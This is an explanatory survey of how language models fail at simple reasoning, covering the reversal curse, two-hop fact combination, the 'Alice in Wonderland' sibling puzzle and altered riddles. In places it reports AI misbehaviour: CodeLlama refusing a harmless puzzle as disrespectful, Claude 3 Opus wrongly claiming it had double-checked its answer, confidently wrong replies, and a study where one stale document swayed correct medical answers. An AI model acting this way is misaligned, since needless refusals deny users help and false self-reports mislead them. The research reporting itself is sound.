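A question about a real person or band often contains clues that narrow the possible answers. Someone who knows that the Boardwalk was in Manchester can start with bands from Manchester. "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" contains no such clue and doesn't indicate that the child is famous. Calderon and colleagues' results for obscure facts fit this account. Written reasoning helped Gemini 3 Pro more with facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages than with those from popular ones, but a gap of 12.5 points remained between the two groups.

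Chaudhry and colleagues also compared written reasoning with adding inferences to the training text, one of the remedies from the previous section. The added inferences did not help with a second set of invented facts, for which the researchers had added none. Written reasoning did help with that set, and on syllogisms from the first set it worked nearly as well as putting all the facts in the prompt. Reversals with no other route to the answer remained the hardest case. The researchers suspect that this is because models store facts in only one direction, and they think new designs or training objectives may solve the problem more efficiently than more computation.

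### Why written reasoning helps recall

Reasoning also improves the recall of single facts, even when there is nothing to reverse or combine. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used models whose reasoning they could switch on and off without changing the stored knowledge. They asked 1,000 questions from each of two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. In one condition, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a single attempt.

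| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Reasoning in which every recalled fact was correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Much of the gain on a single attempt came from the extra computation alone. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found in 2022 that a row of dots gave no benefit. The results may differ because Gemini's training had taught it to use the space before an answer. But on SimpleQA-Verified, filler text stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens and then made the results worse, and it never helped as much as real reasoning.

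The content of the reasoning matters too. Gemini gave a wrong name when asked to answer immediately who the tenth king of Nepal was, but got it right when it reasoned first and listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the related facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of a similar length.

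Recalling facts can also mislead a model, since some may be false. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1 percent of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 32.2 percent of the time when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared answers to the same question, false facts still lowered accuracy, but by much less. This is a serious weakness for listing candidates, which depends on recalling one fact after another correctly.

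*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default reason about stored facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve this reasoning.

### Combining two facts without writing the steps

A related failure involves facts that all run in the forward direction. To answer the two-hop question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it is allowed to write "The performer is John Lennon" first, the second step becomes an ordinary question about a name in its context. Otherwise, it must make both steps internally.

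In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine learned facts, using invented facts to rule out memorized answers. Each of their 693 sets of facts linked three names. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 sets, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question that combines them, answered with and without the intermediate steps written out. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers then asked the two-hop questions.

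All four models in the experiment, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where this could be measured, the correct city was given no higher probability than a random one, much like the correct names in Berglund and colleagues' experiment.

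The order of a model's layers could explain some of this. A transformer works through its layers in a fixed sequence, so it can't look up Hay's birthplace in an early layer if it identifies Hay only in a later one. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama 3 8B to learn the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in the layers above, but accuracy did not improve. Training a middle layer to represent the right spouse didn't help with new people either.

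They suspect that the model represents Hay differently when she is the answer to a question about Russ than when she is the subject of a question about her birthplace. This closely resembles Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse. Zhang and Chen (2026) provide some support for it in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They tested models on two-hop questions whose middle term had not appeared in any two-hop training example, and a standard transformer answered almost none of them. They then built a model that runs through its layers twice and passes the middle term to the second run as an input token. Two of its three versions answered nearly every question when trained only to predict the answer. When training covered every token, as it does for language models, accuracy rose and then fell. A suitable design can therefore fix the problem in a small model, but ordinary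 next-token training may undo some of the benefit.

Balesni and colleagues found three situations in which ordinary models did combine facts without writing out the steps. In two of them, the facts had appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt. In the third, one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and the model had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99 percent of the time and the real ones about 65 percent of the time, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. Shortcuts can't explain that score, though it is only roughly a third of what the model could have achieved by always combining the facts it recalled. The researchers don't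 know why one real fact makes such a difference. They caution that experiments with invented facts can make models look less capable than they are.

Tests that use real facts can overstate how well a model combines them. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer correctly only because her name and "United States" often occur in the same text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last terms may have appeared together in training.

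The newest test of large models is *ImplicitHop* by Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), from October 2026. They built chains of one to six facts from the database Wikidata, such as the year of birth of the director of *Jaws*. They removed chains whose non-neighbouring members were directly linked in the database, and tested each model only on chains whose every fact it knew. Three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered with reasoning switched off:

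- **From memory:** The models got 37 to 64 percent of two-fact chains right, and no more than 12 percent of chains of four or more.
- **From the prompt:** The researchers replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 other chains. The models got every two-fact chain right and at least 94 percent of three-fact chains. With six facts, the best model managed 29 percent.
- **From both:** When the prompt used the real names, the models got 36 to 71 percent of six-fact chains right.

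The scores for combining two real facts are far above the chance-level results with invented facts, so recent models can often combine real facts without writing anything down. Some of that success may come from shortcuts, since two things can occur together in text without a direct link in Wikidata. The scores also show that models can know both facts and fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which a model correctly identified the middle term, but its later layers often did not use it.

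In their other test, Detkov and colleagues found that models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. The prompt listed every connection in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two steps from a given one. The three models named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99 percent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Twelve other models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

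### What models do infer from scattered documents

Despite these failures, several experiments show that models can learn more from their training text than each sentence states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the distances between an unidentified city and known cities. No document named the city, but a model could afterwards identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it without a chain of thought. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. Others, trained on pairs of inputs and outputs of a mathematical function, could describe the function and compute its inverse. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models learned more complex material.

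In an earlier study, Berglund and colleagues similarly found that a fine-tuned model answered in German because it had combined facts from two separate documents. It did this only when the training text contained at least ten paraphrases of each fact.

The difference may come from what training rewards. Treating the unidentified city as Paris makes each distance to it easier to predict, so thousands of examples push the model's weights towards that conclusion. Being able to get from the film to Barrington doesn't make any part of "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" easier to predict. Inverting a function is different from both cases because a model that has worked out the rule "add 5" can calculate that 12 came from 7, while no rule would let it calculate the name of a film's director.

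### Answering from documents

Putting the facts in the prompt solved the basic reversal problem in the first experiments in 2023, and it was still the most reliable method in Chaudhry and colleagues' tests. No systematic study seems to have measured how well current models answer reversed questions with a live search engine, where they must also find the right page. A search index suits this task because it can find a sentence by any word in it, whichever name comes first.

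When a model answers from a document it is given, the accuracy of the answer depends on the document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that a single outdated document made GPT-5.5 abandon 74 of 83 medical answers it had got right without help.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that retrieving past experiences supplies something that learning in the weights lacks. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments with rats in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. They had learned something that was useless at the time and might be useful later. The researchers argue that AI systems mostly fail to do this, and they treat the reversal curse as one example. For a model that has trained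 on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and on no other text about the two, they predict the following:

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Usually wrong |

To test this, they trained small models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented things, using 20 relations and their inverses. The training data contained 20,000 facts in the forward direction and all but 200 of their reversals. The ordinary model learned the forward facts and could reverse a fact given in its prompt, but it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. A second model, which received several earlier training documents with each question, at least one of which was relevant, did very well on the same test.

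The same pattern appeared in tasks that don't involve reversal. In one, a model had to move through a maze to a given object. Training used 15 of the 20 objects in each maze as goals, and the model only passed the other five along the way. Retrieving earlier trips through the maze made it clearly better at finding those five, though it still failed often. The reversal curse may therefore be one case of a broader weakness, that models learn little beyond what helps with their current task.

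The researchers chose the relevant documents themselves, so the experiments show what a model can do with the right documents but don't test whether it can find them, which is the hardest part of a practical system. Retrieval also helped much less if the model had not been trained to use information in its context. When the researchers removed training examples that contained a fact and its reversal together, the model with retrieval answered only about 12 percent of the missing reversals.

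## The question about Alice's brother

Putting a fact in the prompt is the most reliable way to avoid the reversal curse. But *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2024) showed that leading models could also fail a short puzzle when the prompt contained everything they needed. The researchers told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. Most of the models almost never got it right.

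The researchers work mainly at LAION, an open-source AI research organisation, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Their preprint's subtitle included the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown". The peer-reviewed version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), appeared under a milder title in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in January 2026. Nezhurina and colleagues had already said in a revision of the preprint that they were not concluding that models can't reason at all. The larger models often reached a right answer by correct reasoning, but a small change in the question could make them fail. The figures in this section come from the journal version.

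### Four variations of one question

If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1 sisters, whatever N is. The most common mistake is to leave Alice out and answer M. Nezhurina and colleagues call this the AIW problem, after "Alice in Wonderland". They tested it in four variations, which change surface details but are meant to keep the same structure and difficulty.

| Variation | What Alice has | Correct answer | Usual wrong answer |
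|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 | 1 |

The variations matter more to the study than the question itself. Someone who sees that Alice is one of her brother's sisters can answer all four. If a model is usually right on one variation and usually wrong on another, its answers depend on details that should be irrelevant.

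The researchers combined each variation with several instructions. One simply told the model to solve the problem, another told it to think carefully and double-check its solution, and a third added the words "step by step". A control instruction allowed only the final answer. They ran at least 30 trials of each combination. For GPT-4 they ran 60 per variation, which gives a standard error of at most about 6.5 percentage points. In weaker models, some right answers came from two mistakes that canceled out, so the researchers read such responses and corrected the scores by hand.

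### Scores on the original question

Only three models averaged more than 40 percent when they were free to write out their reasoning: GPT-4o (58.9 percent), Claude 3 Opus (50.7) and GPT-4 (48.0). Many others scored close to zero. Cohere's Command R+ and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B never gave a correct answer.

These averages hide large differences between the variations. GPT-4 was almost always wrong on variation 3 and almost always right on variation 4, whichever instruction it received. A difference of that size over 60 trials can't be chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also did well on some variations and very badly on others.

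GPT-4o seems to have done slightly better when it answered without writing out its reasoning. When Nezhurina and colleagues included the trials that allowed only a final answer, its average rose to 65 percent, while the averages of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 fell to 43 and 37 percent.

Success on the AIW problem was also only weakly related to success on standard tests. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 93 percent on GSM8K, a widely used set of school math problems, but 5 percent on the AIW problem. Its predecessor, Llama 2 70B, scored 57 percent on GSM8K and 30 percent on the AIW problem. It is therefore hard to attribute the failures to a general lack of mathematical ability.

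Larger models scored higher within both the Llama 3.1 family, which ranges from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and the Qwen 2.5 family, which the researchers tested from 1.5 to 72 billion. Most models below 8 billion parameters scored close to zero. Scaling therefore improved AIW results, but the largest models of the time still failed some versions of a very easy problem.

The larger models also fluctuated more from one variation to another. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that always gives the wrong answer has no fluctuations until it starts getting some variations right. A model with large fluctuations may therefore be more capable than one with none.

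### Three easier questions about the same family

A model could fail the AIW problem because it can't add, misreads the numbers or doesn't understand what a sister is. To rule out such explanations, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of Alice's family and changed the question.

| Control question | Correct answer | What a model needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Recognize that sisters share their brothers |
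| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Choose addition and carry it out |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Count Alice as a girl, together with her sisters |

They ran each control question 60 times per variation. Models that had scored close to zero on the AIW problem did well on all three, and most of the large fluctuations disappeared. This rules out trouble with reading or adding such small numbers as the cause of the AIW failures.

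The question about the total number of girls is the most useful control, because its answer is also M + 1. Models that could count the girls still failed to identify them as the brother's sisters. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes the missing step as a change of perspective, from treating Alice as the person who has sisters to treating her as one of her brother's sisters. This description is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the same model manages the step with one pair of numbers and not with another.

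The question about Alice's sister is a weak control because a model can answer it correctly by repeating the number next to the word "brothers". The same method gives the usual wrong answer to the AIW problem, where the model repeats the number next to "sisters". A model can therefore score well on this control without considering anyone's point of view except Alice's. Asking how many brothers Alice's brother has would have been a stricter control, because the answer, N − 1, does not appear in the description.

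The controls also worked less well for NuminaMath-7B, a specialized model that had won a competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. It scored close to zero on the AIW problem and much higher on the controls, but its success in counting the girls depended strongly on the numbers used. Difficulty counting Alice among the girls may therefore have contributed to its failure on the AIW problem.

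### Why repeating the question doesn't help

A common remedy for unreliable answers is majority voting, in which the user asks the same question many times and takes the most frequent answer. This works when the model's mistakes are scattered, because no single wrong answer then gets as many votes as the right one.

In variation 3 of the AIW problem, GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B most often gave the same wrong answer, 4, which is the number of Alice's sisters. Voting among each model's responses would therefore have selected the wrong answer for all four. In variation 4, the three strongest of these models mostly gave the right answer, 2.

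If a model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, voting would make the differences between variations larger. A vote over 11 independent attempts is right about 92 percent of the time when each attempt has a 70 percent chance of being right, but only about 8 percent of the time when each has a 30 percent chance.

Asking a model to check its work was no more reliable. In one published example, Claude 3 Opus was told to think carefully about variation 3. It wrote that Alice's sisters were also her brother's sisters, wrongly concluded that he had four, and added that it had double-checked its reasoning and found no mistakes. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still gives this reply as an example of how language models fail on word problems, although the model dates from March 2024.

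In other wrong replies, Llama 3 70B called the question a classic lateral thinking puzzle and counted Alice as her own sister, and CodeLlama-70B refused to answer on the grounds that the question was disrespectful to a person with Down syndrome, though the question mentioned no such person. Many wrong answers also included strong expressions of confidence, which would mislead a user who could not easily check them.

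### What changes between the variations

Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that models fail to recognize the same problem when its numbers change. Their argument depends on the claim that only the numbers change and that this doesn't affect the difficulty. In the original AIW problem, however, the word order also changes. Variations 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while variations 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. The comparison between variations 3 and 4, where GPT-4 went from almost always wrong to almost always right, therefore changes the word order as well as the numbers.

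Word order may matter. In variation 4, the number of sisters comes immediately before the question about sisters, while in variation 3 the number of brothers comes between the two. The results for the original problem alone aren't enough to separate the effect of word order from the effect of the numbers.

A related problem, called AIW Extended, avoids the confusion. Alice and Bob are sister and brother, and the problem gives the number of Alice's sisters, then the number of Bob's brothers. The question is how many brothers Alice has. If Bob has six brothers, Alice has seven, because Bob is her brother too. Every variation uses the same order, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus still did much better on some than on others. Word order may have contributed to the original result, but models were also sensitive to the numbers.

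It is harder to establish that all the variations are equally difficult. With one sister, a model only has to count Alice and her sister. With six, it can't as easily list everyone and is more likely to rely on a calculation. The logical structure is the same, but the first case may be easier in practice. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults, and arguably even children, can easily solve the problem, but they report no test with people. Testing people who answer quickly would show whether they also forget Alice, and whether they do so more often with some numbers than with others.

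The low temperature setting may also have exaggerated the differences between variations. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next token. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model had to choose between two answers and gave the right one a probability of 55 percent, it would choose that answer about 88 percent of the time at this setting. If the probability were 45 percent, it would choose it about 12 percent of the time. A difference of 10 points between two variations would therefore become one of 76 points.

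This calculation is exact only when a single token decides the answer, and most of these models wrote several sentences first. Nezhurina and colleagues also report that other settings did not change the main pattern. Still, a score near 0 or 100 percent at a low temperature doesn't mean the model was equally certain of its answer.

The researchers acknowledge a more general weakness: their variations are not diverse enough. Sixty trials of one sentence measure a model's response to that sentence precisely, but they don't show how it would respond to different sentences. The original problem has only four variations, and all the related problems follow a handful of templates. The study gives strong evidence that models are unreliable on these questions, but weaker evidence about how often they would fail on simple problems in general.

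### Half-siblings and other readings

The answer M + 1 depends on all the brothers and sisters having the same parents, which Nezhurina and colleagues state in their description of the problem but not in the question. If Alice and her brother share only their mother, each may have sisters through their own father who are unrelated to the other. Without the assumption of shared parents, the question strictly speaking has no definite answer.

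This ambiguity doesn't justify the answer that models usually gave. Alice is her brother's sister or half-sister, so a calculation that leaves her out is wrong even if an unusual family makes the total correct. The incorrect reply from Claude 3 Opus also didn't mention half-siblings. It followed the ordinary reading of the question, in which Alice and her brother share the same sisters, but didn't count Alice as one of her brother's sisters.

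A version called AIW Friends removes the ambiguity. In the prompt, Alice has some male and female friends, and all the people mentioned are friends with each other and have no other friends. The question is how many female friends one of Alice's male friends has. If Alice has three male and six female friends, the answer is seven, Alice and her six female friends. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus again did reasonably well on some variations and scored close to zero on others, so ambiguity about parents can't be the main cause of the failures.

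### After the question became public

The researchers made the AIW problem public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved all four variations nearly every time and did equally well on a version with Bob in place of Alice. But its score collapsed on AIW Extended, which was not yet public.

Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published question leaked into training data. To test whether such contamination could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of ordinary instructions and examples generated from the AIW template. The table summarizes the results for both models.

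| Problem | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B before fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AIW problem | Close to 100% | Close to 0% | Close to 100% on most variations |
| Version with Bob in place of Alice | Close to 100% | Not reported | High |
| AIW Extended | Low | Close to 0% | Low |

The experiment shows that training a model on a puzzle can make it look competent without teaching it to solve a closely related one. The fine-tuned Llama model had learned to add one in questions of the familiar form, but not the more general idea that the person named in the question may belong to the group to be counted.

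It doesn't prove that the same thing happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was released less than two months after the puzzle was published, which left little time for the puzzle to enter the training data. Claude 3 Opus, released two months before the puzzle became public, also did badly on AIW Extended, though it got about half of the original questions right. Contamination by the published question can't explain its low score, so AIW Extended may simply be harder for these models. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have improved on the original problem through generally better training and still failed the extended version.

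Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, did much better on the original problem than on AIW Extended. Nezhurina and colleagues again mention contamination as a possible cause. Without access to the training data, an outsider can't tell whether a model has seen the question before or has become better at questions of this kind.

### Cousins and colleagues

To see how models coped with more relations, the researchers wrote a longer problem called AIW+. One variation describes the following family:

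- Alice has one sister and one brother.
- Her mother has two brothers and one sister. This sister has no children, and she has six nephews and nieces.
- Alice's father has two sisters and one brother. This brother has two sons, and he has five nephews and nieces.

The question is how many cousins Alice's sister has. Her cousins are the same as Alice's, and the solution takes four steps:

1. The mother's sister has six nephews and nieces. Three of them are Alice, her sister and her brother, so the other three are cousins.
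2. The father's brother has five nephews and nieces. Three of them are again Alice and her siblings, so the other two are cousins.
3. The father's brother also has two sons, who are cousins as well. This makes four cousins on the father's side.
4. Three cousins on the mother's side and four on the father's side make seven.

In general, if the mother's sister has X nephews and nieces, the father's brother has Y nephews and nieces and K children, and Alice's parents have S children, the number of cousins is

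C = (X − S) + (Y − S + K)

Here S is 3, X is 6, Y is 5 and K is 2, so C is 3 + 4 = 7.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged less than 20 percent on this problem. Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3 (the model from which DeepSeek developed R1) scored around 10 percent or lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached nearly 40 percent, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview was right almost every time.

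These low scores are weaker evidence than those on the original question, because AIW+ requires several steps and its wording is more ambiguous. A person's nephews and nieces may include the children of a spouse's siblings, which the intended solution ignores. The original AIW+ text also introduces the mother's sister with "She also has 1 sister", and a reader could take "she" to mean Alice. But o1-preview's success shows that a model could work out the intended reading.

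The other harder problem, AIW Colleague Circles, is about two groups of colleagues. Alice has three male colleagues and M female colleagues, and they are all colleagues of one another. Bob has two female colleagues and one male colleague, who likewise form a group with him. Matilda is the only person who belongs to both groups. The question is how many female colleagues Matilda has.

Suppose M is 6. Matilda is one of Alice's six female colleagues, so her female colleagues in that group are Alice and the other five women. She also has one female colleague in Bob's group, which makes seven. The answer is M + 1, as in the original problem.

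The six variations differ only in M, so word order can't explain any difference in the scores. Their results are the study's clearest evidence that changing one number can make a model fail. When M went from 1 to 6, o1-preview's accuracy fell from more than 80 percent to less than 60 percent, and the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from above 90 percent to below 10 percent.

Small groups may also be easier for models. GPT-4 did best on the original problem when Alice had one sister, and o1-preview and o3-mini did better on this one when she had one female colleague. In both cases, the right answer is a group of two people, who are easy to list. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did poorly on the AIW+ variation with only two cousins. But if small groups are easier, some of the fluctuations reflect a real difference in difficulty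 for the model, even though the same rule solves every variation.

### Reasoning models

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on AIW Friends, AIW+ and Colleague Circles. They left out the original problem and AIW Extended because recent models might have been trained on them. The table compares average scores on AIW Friends with scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and AIME 2024, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. A distilled model is trained on text written by another model, in this case DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

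| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 41.7% | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

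All these models solved about 90 percent or more of the MATH-500 problems, but their scores on AIW Friends ranged from almost zero to 70 percent. The small models did much worse on AIW Friends than most of the large ones, despite similar mathematics scores. Training methods may explain some of this. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a paper on choosing training questions for reasoning models, reports experiments with selecting questions that resembled olympiad problems. Practice on such problems could improve competition scores without making a model more reliable on an easy question about friends.

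The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score of 0.3 percent is the hardest result to interpret. Lack of size can't be the reason, since a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.7 percent. The underlying model can't be the reason either, since s1.1-32B also started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and had the highest score in the table. Such a consistent failure suggests that the model misread the question in the same way each time or that something went wrong in the test. Nezhurina and colleagues note that this model is an exception but don't explain why.

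Reasoning models as a group did better than conventional ones. Averaged over all three problems, most of the reasoning models with 32 billion parameters scored between 30 and 60 percent, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20 percent. The improvement required little new training. The developers of s1.1-32B used about 1,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, none related to the AIW problem. These examples probably taught the model to write out and check its reasoning at greater length, and so to make better use of what it had already learned. So few examples are unlikely to have taught it how families and friendships work.

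Even with longer reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and the distilled models were unreliable, doing much better on some variations than on others. On AIW+, the distilled Llama model with 70 billion parameters was right nearly every time on two of the variations and less than 40 percent of the time on another. Reinforcement learning did not clearly help, since the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with it, fluctuated about as much as that of the models trained only on examples of reasoning.

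The best results came from o1-preview and o3-mini, which both averaged above 70 percent over the three problems. The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong fluctuations, but the chart of average scores describes the fluctuations of both models as weak. Both models handled AIW+ well, but o3-mini's score on Colleague Circles depended almost entirely on which number the question contained. Averaging over all three problems hides this failure, so the introduction describes o3-mini more accurately.

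The results for OpenAI's smaller model, o1-mini, are another reason not to generalize from one problem to the next. It did much worse than o1-preview on AIW+, where most of its scores were well below 20 percent, but its scores rose again on Colleague Circles. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that they can't rule out contamination in any model whose training data is secret, which includes all three of these OpenAI models.

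### What is known about newer models

The newest OpenAI model in the study is o3-mini, released on January 31, 2025. No published AIW results appear to cover the flagship models that followed it. The low scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus come from an earlier generation, so they are not evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The weakness may still exist, however, since o3-mini solved some of the problems almost perfectly and still failed when one number changed.

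Right answers from a new model would now prove little, as with the Tom Cruise question, because the original problem has been public since May 2024 and the journal article includes most of the other prompts with their answers. A convincing retest would need new templates with the same structure, many more variations of each, and a comparison with people.

The closest recent evidence comes from other puzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles that depend on a trick and on similar questions without one. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 98.8 percent of the riddles correctly but 30.1 percent of the versions without a trick, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8 and 91.1 percent.

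## Other simple problems that fail when reworded

Claude Opus 4.6 probably failed so many of the questions without a trick because it recognized the riddles they resembled and answered those instead. Other well-known failures on easy questions have different causes. A model may use an irrelevant detail in its calculation, be unable to see the letters in a word directly, or miss an unstated condition. A better model can overcome one of these weaknesses but not the others, so each needs its own test.

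### Familiar puzzles with the difficulty removed

In an old riddle, a car accident kills a boy's father and injures the boy. The surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the listener has to realize that the surgeon is his mother. If the riddle is changed to include the fact that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that recalls the original may still answer "his mother" when asked who the surgeon is.

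Models can fail in the same way on river-crossing puzzles. In the classic puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. If the question mentions only a farmer and a goat, one trip is enough. A model that follows the familiar solution adds unnecessary return trips.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation, arguing that a model trained to predict text will be more accurate when the task, the input and the correct answer are common in its training text, even where how common they are should make no difference. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. It was right 51 percent of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13 percent when it was improbable, although the decoding procedure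 is the same in both cases.

Bayes' rule shows how a common answer can remain more probable than the right one after a riddle is reworded. Suppose that "mother" follows texts resembling the surgeon riddle 50 times as often as "father", and that the changed words favour "father" by 10 to 1. With these invented numbers, the model responds to the change, but the odds are still 50 × 1/10, or 5 to 1, for "mother".

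*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect on 97 well-known puzzles, changing a few words or numbers in each to make it trivial. One puzzle concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

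The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two. Subtracting 1 and adding 2 have the same effect on the remainder after division by 3, so counts that start with different remainders always have different remainders. Here the remainders start at 1, 0 and 2. If all the chameleons had one colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have equal remainders.

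The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair up, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the trivial versions, often because they reused steps from the harder solution.

The researchers then rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles, keeping the logic but changing the setting. The chameleons became supporters of three football clubs, and when supporters of two different clubs met, they converted to the third. Every model did better on the rewritten versions, so the models could often do the reasoning but had been misled by the familiar wording. The test covered models up to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

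*The Riddle Riddle*, from 2026, also compares models with people. It used 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that three days have passed.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

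The researchers also gave the models the first 40 percent of each riddle and asked them to continue it. Some models reproduced up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. When models had memorized a riddle better, they were more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version, which directly supports the memory explanation.

None of the nine models used an extended reasoning mode, and they were prompted for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the averages don't show how they would do with more reasoning. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. It averaged 91 percent across the original and altered riddles combined, and took most of the altered ones literally.

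Longer reasoning can also lead a model back to the known solution. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version of the Fibonacci puzzle, in which a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows each month. In the altered version, the pair is permanently infertile, so there is still one pair at the end. A model without extended reasoning got this right. A reasoning model dismissed the literal reading as trivial, assumed the infertility was temporary, and calculated the usual growth. A single example doesn't show how common this mistake is.

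Open questions are also difficult to score because they may have several defensible answers. *The Riddle Riddle* accepted alternatives that made logical sense. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) instead turned some open riddles into a choice of two answers. For example, the original version of one riddle asks how a dog crossed a river without a bridge and without getting its fur wet. The new version asks whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The two-answer format is easier to score, but it gives the model an idea it was supposed to come up with itself.

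### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

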